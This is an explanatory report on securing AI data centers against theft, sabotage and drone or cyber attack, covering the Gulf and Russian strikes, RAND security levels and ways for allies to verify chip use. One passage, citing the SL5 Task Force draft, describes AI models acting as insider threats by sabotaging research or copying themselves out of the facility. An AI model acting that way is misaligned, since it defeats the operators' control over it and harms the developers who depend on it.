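# Secure AI data centers: resisting sabotage and showing allies how the chips are used

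## What is a secure AI data center, and why would allies want to know how its chips are used?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. The equipment is expensive, the models are valuable and the location is publicly known, so a rival state, a criminal group or a disgruntled employee could have reasons to attack it. A secure AI data center is one whose operator can protect its secrets, keep its results correct and keep its machines running despite such an attack. Whether a data center is secure depends on who is attacking it. A fence and good passwords will stop an amateur but do little against a foreign intelligence service.

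Governments allied with the host country may also want evidence of what the chips are doing, and the operator has to supply it without revealing models, customers or the layout of the defenses.

### The parts of the site

The basic component is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Fast memory in the same package holds the model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Accelerators depend on ordinary processors in the same host server to feed them data and start their programs.

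AI data centers keep their servers in unusually dense racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The rack's processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in a conventional data center usually draws.

A large training job needs far more than one rack. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two layers of network that let tens of thousands of chips work as one machine. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a second high-speed network joins the racks. Because the chips exchange intermediate results constantly during training, one failed server can halt a run that has been going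 for weeks. At this scale, some hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour. Operators save checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model, so that they can restart without losing everything.

Guo and Tomlinson place three further zones around the computing hall. A storage zone holds the training data and finished models, an access zone handles traffic with the outside world, and a management zone lets administrators configure and monitor the rest. The management zone connects to a small controller on each server's main board that works independently of the server's operating system. A technician can use this controller to restart a machine or replace its built-in software from another room, and an intruder who gained access to the same controls could do the same.

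The data center also needs equipment for power and cooling. Power comes from the grid, on-site generating stations or both, usually with diesel generators as backup. Plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 of these generators. Air cannot remove heat fast enough from such dense racks, so pumps push liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and large chillers release it outdoors. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the power that the computers need, according to Epoch AI's count across 99 sites. The computers that control power, cooling, fire suppression and doors are called operational technology. They don't run AI models, but the accelerators cannot run for long without them.

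Finally, there are the people who build the data center and those who work in it, such as guards, technicians, network administrators and outside contractors. About 3,000 workers were on the site of OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Epoch AI concludes that vetting everyone on such a project is hard and that hiding the project is harder, since rows of chillers are plainly visible in satellite images. A reporter who toured a facility for Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) found it remarkably uneventful and came away convinced that companies can show the public how these places work without revealing proprietary information. That is encouraging for allied inspection, but a visitor looking at the racks and pipes can't tell whether a rack is training a weapons model or answering customer emails.

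### Theft, corruption and stoppage

Security engineers distinguish three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data, the software or the results. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Theft breaches confidentiality. In this report, sabotage means deliberate damage to integrity or availability.

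*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern models from Meta and Mistral. The developers still had working copies but, as with any stolen model, had lost control over who else could use them.

The clearest example of corruption comes from the laboratory. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attacks on GPU memory altered a model and substantially reduced its accuracy while the machine kept running. Poisoned training data can have a similar effect.

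An attack does not have to be subtle to shut down a data center. NotPetya, a malicious program that wiped the computers it infected, cost its many victims more than $10 billion in total, according to an estimate that RAND cites. It did not target AI facilities in particular, but an operator whose servers no longer start has the same problem whatever the attacker intended.

The three harms differ in how an operator discovers them and what can be done afterward. Thieves who copy a model leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and no repair can undo the theft. An operator notices a stoppage at once, and the damage depends mostly on how long recovery takes. Corruption is hard to identify because innocent faults look the same. Some defective chips pass factory tests and then return wrong results without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. An operator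 who sees a model training badly therefore has several ordinary explanations to check before suspecting sabotage.

Much of the best-known work on AI security covers only theft. RAND limited its 2024 study to the theft of model weights and said that integrity and availability were important but out of scope. This narrower focus allowed some simple defenses. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a defender can make them harder to steal by capping how much data leaves the protected network. The defender can also keep very few copies and, at the highest security level, use an air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside.

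Measures against theft may not stop sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out of the data center. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from disabling the cooling pumps, and an air gap doesn't keep the power on. Some of these measures also slow recovery. RAND's highest security level gives security strong priority over availability, so technicians may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault. Keeping few copies of the weights involves a similar tradeoff, because each spare copy helps with recovery after a disaster but also gives thieves another target.

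Guards, staff vetting, signed software and supplier checks hinder both thieves and saboteurs. But the two kinds of protection overlap only partly, and later documents still cover them unevenly. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models. Its stated aims are confidentiality and integrity. Guo and Tomlinson discuss attacks that stop a service, but leave the building, the staff and the control of power and cooling to a separate NIST effort. Of the three goals, availability under deliberate attack seems to have received the least attention.

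That gap could be serious. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) argued that sabotage becomes more attractive as rivals' capabilities become similar. A state that already has a comparable model gains little by stealing another, but slowing a competitor could still decide the race, especially once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Even hidden sabotage with a gradual effect could waste enough resources to put a developer well behind. Thiergart said nobody knows whether a delay would have to last days, weeks or months to be decisive. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has attempted such sabotage.

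### Who might attack, and with what

External saboteurs include state agencies, criminal gangs and terrorist organizations. They may attack over the network, through a supplier or by physically breaking in. Internal saboteurs are people with legitimate access, such as employees, contractors and administrators. The two groups overlap in practice, since an outside agency can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired.

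AI systems are a newer kind of insider threat. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, published a preliminary draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that a compromised model, or one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility. They expect defenses against state attackers to cover much of this risk, and their first version contains no measures specific to it.

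The usual measure of an attacker's capacity is RAND's scale of five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, based on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the protection a system needs against one class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions of those classes, with a rough size for each operation.

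| Level | Attacker it should stop | Comparable operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
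| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber institutions | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure and access from decades of work |

The top security level, SL5, assumes a much stronger attacker than the level below it. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the SL5 attacker as their main adversary. It has the equivalent of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, and a budget of up to $1 billion. That is a lot for one operation, but only about 3 percent of the $32 billion that Epoch AI gives as the cost of the Abilene site and its equipment. A state that considered such a site decisive might be willing to spend that much.

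It is an open question whether anyone can defend against this attacker. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but defines SL5 only as a system for which someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach. Its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL5 Task Force wants to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but that guess is now well over a year old.

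An SL rating is also a rather poor guide to how well a site can keep running under sabotage, because RAND's experts rated an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to stealing the weights. Stealing terabytes undetected is a different task from breaking equipment. An insider with a key to the pump room counts as an SL3 threat, but could perhaps shut down a site whose weights are safe from much stronger attackers. At the upper end of the scale, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, observes that physical attacks and attacks on operational technology become more relevant once a defender considers capable states.

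### Why an ally would ask, and the tools for an answer

An ally's interest in how the chips are used depends on its stake in the site. An ally may host the site. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, predicts that shortages of energy and permits will push many data centers outside the West. A host provides land and a lot of electricity (the largest site that Epoch AI knew of when it wrote its overview would take about 9 percent of Britain's power), so it may reasonably ask what the machines are for. A country that supplied the chips or the capital will want to know that the recipient is keeping to the terms. Partners in a joint project may want proof that each gets its agreed share of computing time. An ally with no stake could still fear exclusion from the most capable systems, or suspect that a site described as civilian is secretly doing military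 work. These motives are inferred from the allies' interests, not from demands that governments have made. But Epoch AI does note that once a data center is built, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using its computing power.

The host, called the prover in some papers, is the party whose data center is being checked, and the verifier is the party checking it. An ally can be the host of one data center and the verifier of another. The verifier may want to establish anything from how many chips a data center has to what kind of work they do.

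Attestation is a signed report from a chip that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's root of trust, a key and a small piece of built-in logic that the chip's other security checks depend on. Some processors can also attest to a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner and operating system.

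A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of a set of data. The host gives the verifier the fingerprint now and keeps the data private. If the verifier later examines the data, a matching fingerprint confirms that the host has not changed it.

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable without altering it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using taps that both sides have vetted to record random samples of the traffic between parts of a cluster. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world to produce hashes that serve as commitments to the data. An auditor can later require the host to send the matching data to a verification facility, a sealed site that both sides trust. The facility checks the records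 and releases only the verdict.

A side channel is information that leaks through a physical effect such as power draw, timing or radio emission. Attackers can use these leaks to work out secrets such as encryption keys, and IAPS thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. Verifiers can use similar measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes comparing a site's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips, to check for undeclared ones. The host has to decide how detailed a reading to allow, because a power trace that reassures an ally might also help a spy.

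## How can the site be protected from drones, explosives and other physical attack?

Until 2026 there was little public evidence on how well a large data center withstands military attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone came down near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The sites ran banking apps and delivery services, and nobody has reported that they were training leading AI models. But they depended on power, cooling and fire protection, as any AI data center does.

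### What happened to Amazon's sites

The explosions caused only part of the damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* includes an AWS statement that lists structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* also reports water damage, and adds that the authorities had to cut the electricity.

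Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarizes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. In the worst-hit building, 14 server racks were out of service and five more were affected, water had come in, and the cooling had failed. This account is secondhand, and the count may be an early one. If it is roughly right, the long outage was probably due more to damage to the building and its services than to smashed computers.

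AWS plans for the loss of a data center by dividing each region into at least three "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network. The zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other, and the design assumes that only one will fail at a time. In the UAE, two of the three zones failed. Bahrain at first lost only one, to a local power problem. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 24, and a second AWS site there was damaged in April. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS eventually admitted the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

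Repairs have been slow. At the end of April, Amazon expected them to take several more months. On September 15, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in mec1-az2 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It said the same of data held only in Bahrain. That month, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 130 services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each. In late October, nearly eight months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described Bahrain and parts of the UAE as offline. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

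Further attacks interrupted the work, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment. Customers who could move their systems elsewhere did much better. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, switched to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day.

### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex within four days. The sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, and two shut down completely (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). Further strikes hit data centers of the bank Sber and the social network VK. Experts expected repairs to take months or years (Euronews, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*,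 2026).

Yandex restored its main services sooner than that, by the end of October. By then its engineers had also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. Yandex gave these details in a December 2 broadcast, reported in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). According to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), Yandex could not recover 2.84 percent of the customer data in its cloud, and blamed badly damaged equipment and customers who had kept no backups on the platform. Yandex says customers who used its backup tools lost nothing.

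Reports disagree about whether the strikes damaged the AI hardware. The three sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. Yandex cooled these halls directly with outside air. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, which claimed that the cooling system had drawn soot from the fires into the racks and caused widespread short circuits. T-invariant thought that cleaning could take up to half a year and that replacing the damaged chips would take years because of sanctions. Yandex then said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports. Yandex has an obvious interest in saying so, and no independent inspection has settled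 the matter. Even by Yandex's account, the supercomputers were still offline on October 26, about two weeks after the last of the three strikes.

Yandex recovered much faster than AWS, perhaps because it had surviving sites in the same country and struck deals with rival cloud companies to take in its customers. AWS may also have felt less pressure to restore service there because it had advised its customers to leave the region. This is a guess from two cases, but surviving capacity elsewhere seems to have mattered at least as much as the strength of the buildings.

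### Could a cheap attack do the same?

Iran and Ukraine both have large drone forces. A peacetime saboteur would have far fewer resources, but might still be able to do serious damage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes attacks costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion data center out of action for more than six months. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security.

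The brothers spent a year investigating and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data center builders. In November 2024, they toured a data center containing AI clusters with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One operator judged that an attacker could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's security lead told the brothers that it would take at least six months, and possibly a year, to get running again after such a strike.

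Readers can't check the estimate, because the authors removed the name of the component and the method at their sources' request. That was surely the right decision, but the figures therefore rest on the judgment of a few people, and nobody carried out the attack to test them. The brothers also gave Perrigo a secondhand account, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, of a real attack on a component of a similar site. The attack would have taken the site offline for months if it had succeeded.

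OpenAI told TIME, which published Perrigo's article, that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Those claims concerned flaws that could let someone steal models, so OpenAI's reply doesn't address the physical attack. The Gulf strikes have since made the estimate of six months or more look reasonable, but they don't confirm the price.

Edouard Harris also warned in the TIME interview that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" that no retrofit would bring up to the required level. The report says that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, which is compatible with his warning if he was talking about protection against a determined state. An operator can fix one known weakness in a finished building, but it is much harder to move the power plant, widen the grounds or replace every foreign-made transformer. Harris and Harris therefore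 want people who have carried out operations of this kind to advise on new sites at the design stage, and they suggest attacking small prototypes before anyone builds the full-sized version.

### Distance, walls and fire compartments

Distance is the oldest protection against a bomb. Engineers call the gap between the building and the nearest point that a bomber can reach the standoff distance. As a rule of thumb, two explosions produce about the same peak pressure if they have the same scaled distance Z, where R is the distance and W the weight of the explosive:

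Z = R / W^(1/3)

Blast pressure depends on the distance divided by the cube root of the explosive's weight, so doubling the distance means an attacker needs eight times as much explosive to produce the same pressure. The main cost is the extra land. Adding the distance causes little or no delay at a new site in open country, but an existing site with neighbors on all sides may be unable to add it.

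A site's exposure to aircraft and drones depends on its distance from hostile territory and other likely targets, not on its standoff from the fence. The Gulf sites lie within 200 miles of Iran. The planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has itself been attacked, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Moving a planned campus costs little compared with losing it, but a new location may need new permits and a new grid connection, both of which take time.

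Barriers keep vehicles and intruders at the chosen distance. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, explains that operators already use vehicle barriers, fences, cameras and doors that resist forced entry because they have long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives. Most of this equipment can be added to a working site without stopping the computers, so installing it causes little delay. It also helps against thieves, but it would not have stopped any of the drones in the Gulf or Russia.

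Blast-resistant construction, such as reinforced concrete and blast-proof windows, protects the people and computers inside from pressure and flying debris. It could keep the damage from a small drone repairable, but is much less likely to do so for a large missile. The concrete is fairly straightforward to add during construction, but adding it later requires heavy building work around running machines.

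The bigger difficulty is that much of the essential equipment stands outside the walls. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points to the cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines around a typical site, and quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who says that losing some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. Chillers have to release heat into the open air, so an operator can't seal them in concrete but can place them in several groups separated by walls, so that one explosion doesn't destroy them all. Connecting each group to more than one hall costs more because it requires extra pipes and valves, and it is also far easier to do before construction than after.

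Fire compartments apply the same idea indoors. Fire-resistant walls and doors divide the building into sections, and a fire in one section should burn out or meet the sprinklers before it reaches the next. Given what happened in the Gulf, the compartments should also stop water and smoke from spreading. Each would need its own drainage, a way to close its air intakes, and its own power supply, so that firefighters can cut the electricity in one hall without shutting down the rest. Gas suppression systems avoid the water damage, but they need a closed room, and an explosion may leave a hole in the wall. Compartments don't prevent damage from the first hit, but they might have kept the loss of 14 racks from becoming the loss of a building. AWS hasn't published enough about the layout to be sure.

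### Air defense and underground halls

Nets and electronic jamming are among the cheaper protections against drones, according to EnterpriseAM's security analysts. A net catches a small drone before it reaches a chiller, and a crew can probably put one up in weeks. Jamming disrupts the signals that some drones need for navigation or control, but has no effect on a drone that can find its way without them. It can also interfere with other people's signals, so an operator usually needs government permission.

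Interceptors, which shoot down drones or missiles, are among the more expensive defenses. The Gulf states already had them in March, but some of the more than 2,800 drones and missiles fired at the UAE during the war still reached the data centers. Bahrain's air defenses did stop several Iranian attacks in mid-November, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns citizens in Bahrain of flight disruptions, attacks after recent hostilities* (2026). This is evidence that interception works, but Iran said it was aiming at US military positions, so it doesn't show how well interceptors protect a data center.

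Even a very good air defense can let a drone through when many arrive. Suppose it stops 95 percent of drones, each independently of the others, and 20 arrive. The chance of stopping them all is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so at least one gets through nearly two times out of three. The 95 percent is an invented figure, and real results depend on the weapons on both sides. Because a drone may get through, the site also needs compartments and spare equipment to limit the damage it can do.

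Few companies could run such a defense themselves. Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, argues that data centers are no harder to defend than oil refineries or desalination plants, which the Gulf states have protected for years. On this view, governments should extend their existing defenses to data centers. That would be quicker than buying new systems, but any air-defense battery used to cover a data center would be unavailable elsewhere.

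Building underground protects the computers from most of what a drone can carry. Larry Hall, whose company Survival Condo sells bunkers, told Jones that a new hardened data center underground costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as a new one above ground. Those prices exclude power, cooling and servers. He expects construction to take over three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. These are a seller's estimates for his own product, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data center.

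Still, they give a sense of scale. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, mostly because of the chips. If building underground adds $1,000 per square foot, a million square feet would add $1 billion, or 2 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. Five million square feet would add 10 percent. So if Hall's prices hold at this scale, which is very uncertain, cost may be less of an obstacle than delay. A developer who believes the next two years will decide the AI race is unlikely to accept an extra year of construction.

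An underground hall still needs cooling, and the chillers would normally stay on the surface. An attacker who can't reach the chips could still stop them by hitting the chillers, so building underground seems best suited to protecting things that are hard to replace, such as stored data and the chips themselves. Officials in the UAE are considering underground or mountain sites for highly sensitive data. Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that his country is also moving digital infrastructure underground (*Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia*, 2026).

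### Spare parts and spare sites

Spare transformers and chillers can shorten an outage considerably, though they don't prevent an attack. After an attack, the operator has to wait until the site is safe to enter, then wait for replacement parts, then install and test them. Harris and Harris found that many critical parts are on back order for several years, and that some come mostly or only from China. They expect Chinese deliveries to slow if competition over AI intensifies. An operator with a spare in a warehouse skips the wait for delivery. The warehouse has to be some distance from the site, or the same attack could destroy the spare.

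Spare large transformers are expensive, but they can reduce the time that costly chips sit idle. If a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion and we assume its equipment lasts five years (too short for the buildings), each day of downtime wastes about $27 million. At that rate, spares that shorten an outage by even a month would save around $800 million, provided an attack or an ordinary breakdown occurs. Operators have to order spares from the same overloaded factories that supply other sites, so ordering early is much better than ordering late, though it may delay somebody else's data center.

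Dispersal, or spreading the computers over several sites, is the response that the UAE seems to prefer. The government is likely to replace the single campus of 10 square miles with a network of sites across the country, sources told Reuters for Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Construction of the first gigawatt, which is already under way, would go on as before. (OpenAI, the intended first tenant, had still not signed a lease in September.)

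How much dispersal helps depends on what the computers are doing. Suppose the choice is between one 1-gigawatt site and five 200-megawatt sites, and each site has a 10 percent chance of being knocked out over some period, independent of the others.

| Arrangement | Work that continues if one site is lost | Chance that all work stops |
|---|---|---|
| One site of 1 gigawatt | None | 10% |
| Five sites, each able to run alone | 80% | 0.001% |
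| Five sites, one training run that needs all of them | None | 41% |

Answering users' questions fits the second row, because each site holds a copy of the model and can keep working when another goes offline. A training run that needs all five sites fits the third row. Its chance of getting through the period is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, which is lower than if it ran at a single site. Dispersal helps the run only if engineers have set it up to continue on four sites and have stored recent checkpoints outside the site that was hit, even though the extra copies add a risk of theft.

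An attacker who can hit one site can often hit several in the same week, as happened in both the Gulf and Russia. The losses are then not independent, and the true chance of losing all five sites is much higher than 0.001 percent. Sites need to be far enough apart that the same attacker, or at least the same wave of drones, can't reach them all. Each site also needs its own guards and air defense, and five square sites have about 2.2 times as much fence as one square site with the same total area.

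Data is simpler to protect than computing power. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. The experience of AWS and Yandex customers supports this.

The costs of these measures add up. Winter-Levy, who already opposed putting American AI data centers in the Gulf before the war, told EnterpriseAM that hardening makes the economics of building there look much more difficult. An operator with a limited budget would probably do best to start with backups in another region, critical spares, nets and separate groups of chillers. These are comparatively quick to put in place, and they are also useful if the damage is accidental.

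### Should data centers stay vulnerable?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the vulnerability of data centers has a benefit, because it can discourage states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

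The argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone, so rivals have strong reasons to stop any such project. They would notice it in time, through spying if necessary, and could disable it with covert sabotage and cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing the data centers. Every government knows this, the argument goes, so none makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence. The authors believe that the major powers are already in roughly this position. They want to make it more stable, for example by putting data centers far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

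The 2026 strikes support one of these premises, that a state can put large data centers out of action for months. They give less support to the rest. Yandex says its supercomputers survived, and a developer with copies of its model elsewhere can resume once it finds enough chips. Sabotage of this kind delays a developer, and a rival might have to repeat it many times. The strikes did not drive investors away either. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had mostly continued, despite open Iranian threats. Iran was fighting a war, not trying to prevent superintelligence, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that builders will accept considerable risk.

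Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. They could miss a breakthrough that needed less computing power than expected, or attack because of a false alarm. A threat to attack may also be hard to believe, because bombing a data center in the United States or China means attacking a nuclear power. A government might well decide that stopping a rival's uncertain lead in AI isn't worth that risk.

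A country could also use sabotage to win the race to superintelligence. Former intelligence professionals described a scenario to Harris and Harris in which China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, and then quietly disrupts the company's work while China's own developers finish. If this scenario is realistic, vulnerable data centers give rivals more reason to race.

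Under MAIM, a site that no rival could disable would remove the deterrent, and a rival who saw one being built might prefer to attack before it was finished. This is a reason not to secretly build such a site for superintelligence. Operators still have reason to protect the chillers, because criminals and terrorists can also afford a $20,000 attack, and their attacks do nothing to keep the peace between states.

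Covert sabotage by a state is harder to protect against. Harris and Harris don't think perfect security is possible. They want sites strong enough that any successful attack would reveal who was behind it, which would make retaliation a credible threat. But MAIM relies on covert sabotage as a milder step before open force. If hardening rules that out, a rival who feels threatened has to choose between bombing the site and doing nothing. Attacks might become less likely, but any that did happen would be more dangerous. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and the strikes of 2026 provide little evidence because in both cases the countries were already at war.

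## How can power and cooling be protected from digital attack?

An intruder who gained access to the site's operational technology could stop the chillers and shut the site down from another country. Without breaking in, a customer who rents enough accelerators could time their work so that the site's power draw swings up and down, which may disturb both the grid and the site's own electrical equipment. Intruders have already caused physical effects through control systems elsewhere, but attacks using power swings seem to exist only in research so far.

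### From the grid to the chips

Electricity arrives at high voltage, and transformers step it down in stages before it reaches the racks. Each stage has its own controllers.

| Link | What it does | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and transformers | Bring in power and lower its voltage | Protective relays, which open circuit breakers when they sense a fault |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Carries the load through short disturbances, usually on batteries | Built-in electronics, plus the operator's rules for leaving the grid |
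| Generators | Supply the site during long outages | Engine controllers and transfer switches |
| Rack power equipment | Distributes power and converts it to the low voltage that chips need | Power-supply firmware and metering units |
| Liquid cooling | Moves heat from the chips to the chillers | Industrial controllers, overseen by building-management software |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid. Its *Incident Review* describes three types of uninterruptible power supply (UPS): central units of 2 to 5 megawatts, units of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks, and units that use a flywheel until a diesel engine starts. The batteries last only long enough for the grid to recover or a generator to take over.

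Cooling may leave even less time. If heat stops leaving a rack, the time until its coolant gets too hot is roughly

t = m × c × ΔT / P

where m is the mass of the coolant, c the heat that a kilogram absorbs per degree, ΔT the permissible rise in temperature and P the rack's power. Suppose the chillers stop, the pumps keep running, and each rack's share of the loop is 100 kilograms of water that can safely warm by 20 degrees Celsius. Water absorbs 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so a 100-kilowatt rack would use up its margin in 84 seconds. A conventional 10-kilowatt rack with the same water would have 14 minutes. The quantities of water are invented, but the tenfold difference comes directly from the power. If the pumps stop too, only the small amount of coolant inside the metal plates can absorb the heat, and the chips may have just seconds.

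If cooling fails, a sudden shutdown is more likely than ruined hardware, because modern chips slow down and then switch themselves off when they overheat. A tank of chilled water can delay overheating by a few minutes. The pumps also need battery power, because if the UPS feeds only the computers, they will keep producing heat in a power cut with nothing to remove it.

### Intruders in the control systems

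In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing stores to throw away stock. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the case. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid as earlier examples of digital intrusion with physical consequences. None of these targets was a data center, but a supermarket's refrigeration does much the same job as a data center's chillers. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that tampering with cooling controls could force a shutdown or overheat the accelerators, but it gives no example.

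The basic defense is to separate the networks. An intruder who gets into the office network through a malicious email should not be able to reach the cooling pumps, and neither should a tenant renting accelerators. WilmerHale recommends separate networks for power, cooling, building controls, physical security, life safety, offices and tenants. This is standard security advice, not the result of an experiment on AI data centers. Separation limits how far an intruder can get, but a single forgotten connection between networks can let the intruder through.

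Equipment suppliers often provide that connection. They use remote access to diagnose faults in chillers and generators, sometimes through channels that bypass the operator's security. WilmerHale recommends keeping remote access off by default and requiring approval, strong authentication, a time limit and a log for each exception. This may slow repairs. The firm also advises operators to test whether the site can run safely without supplier support or outside connections, and to look for intruders who are already inside. US agencies warn that state-sponsored hackers have already gained access to American infrastructure networks for use in a crisis.

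A one-way monitoring link, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall. It typically has a light transmitter at the protected end of an optical fiber and only a receiver at the other end, so temperature and power readings can leave the control network but no command can return along that fiber. The link could also send power readings to an ally without giving the ally access to the network. But engineers have to make adjustments on site and carry software updates in by hand, and an infected update would still get in.

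Hard-wired cutoffs are the last resort if someone has taken over the controllers. A temperature switch can disconnect a rack's power through its own wires, with no software for an intruder to change. Manual valves and local pump controls let technicians keep coolant flowing while they disconnect the compromised computers. A cutoff protects the hardware by shutting it down, so an attacker who can warm the coolant can still cause an outage. Faulty sensors can also trigger the cutoff. Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces false shutdowns, and giving each cooling loop its own cutoff prevents one bad reading from stopping the whole hall.

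Data diodes and hard-wired cutoffs are mature in other industries, but no one seems to have published a test of either against a capable attacker in an AI data center. Operators probably shouldn't wait for such a test before installing them, since both are fairly simple and neither depends on recognizing the attack.

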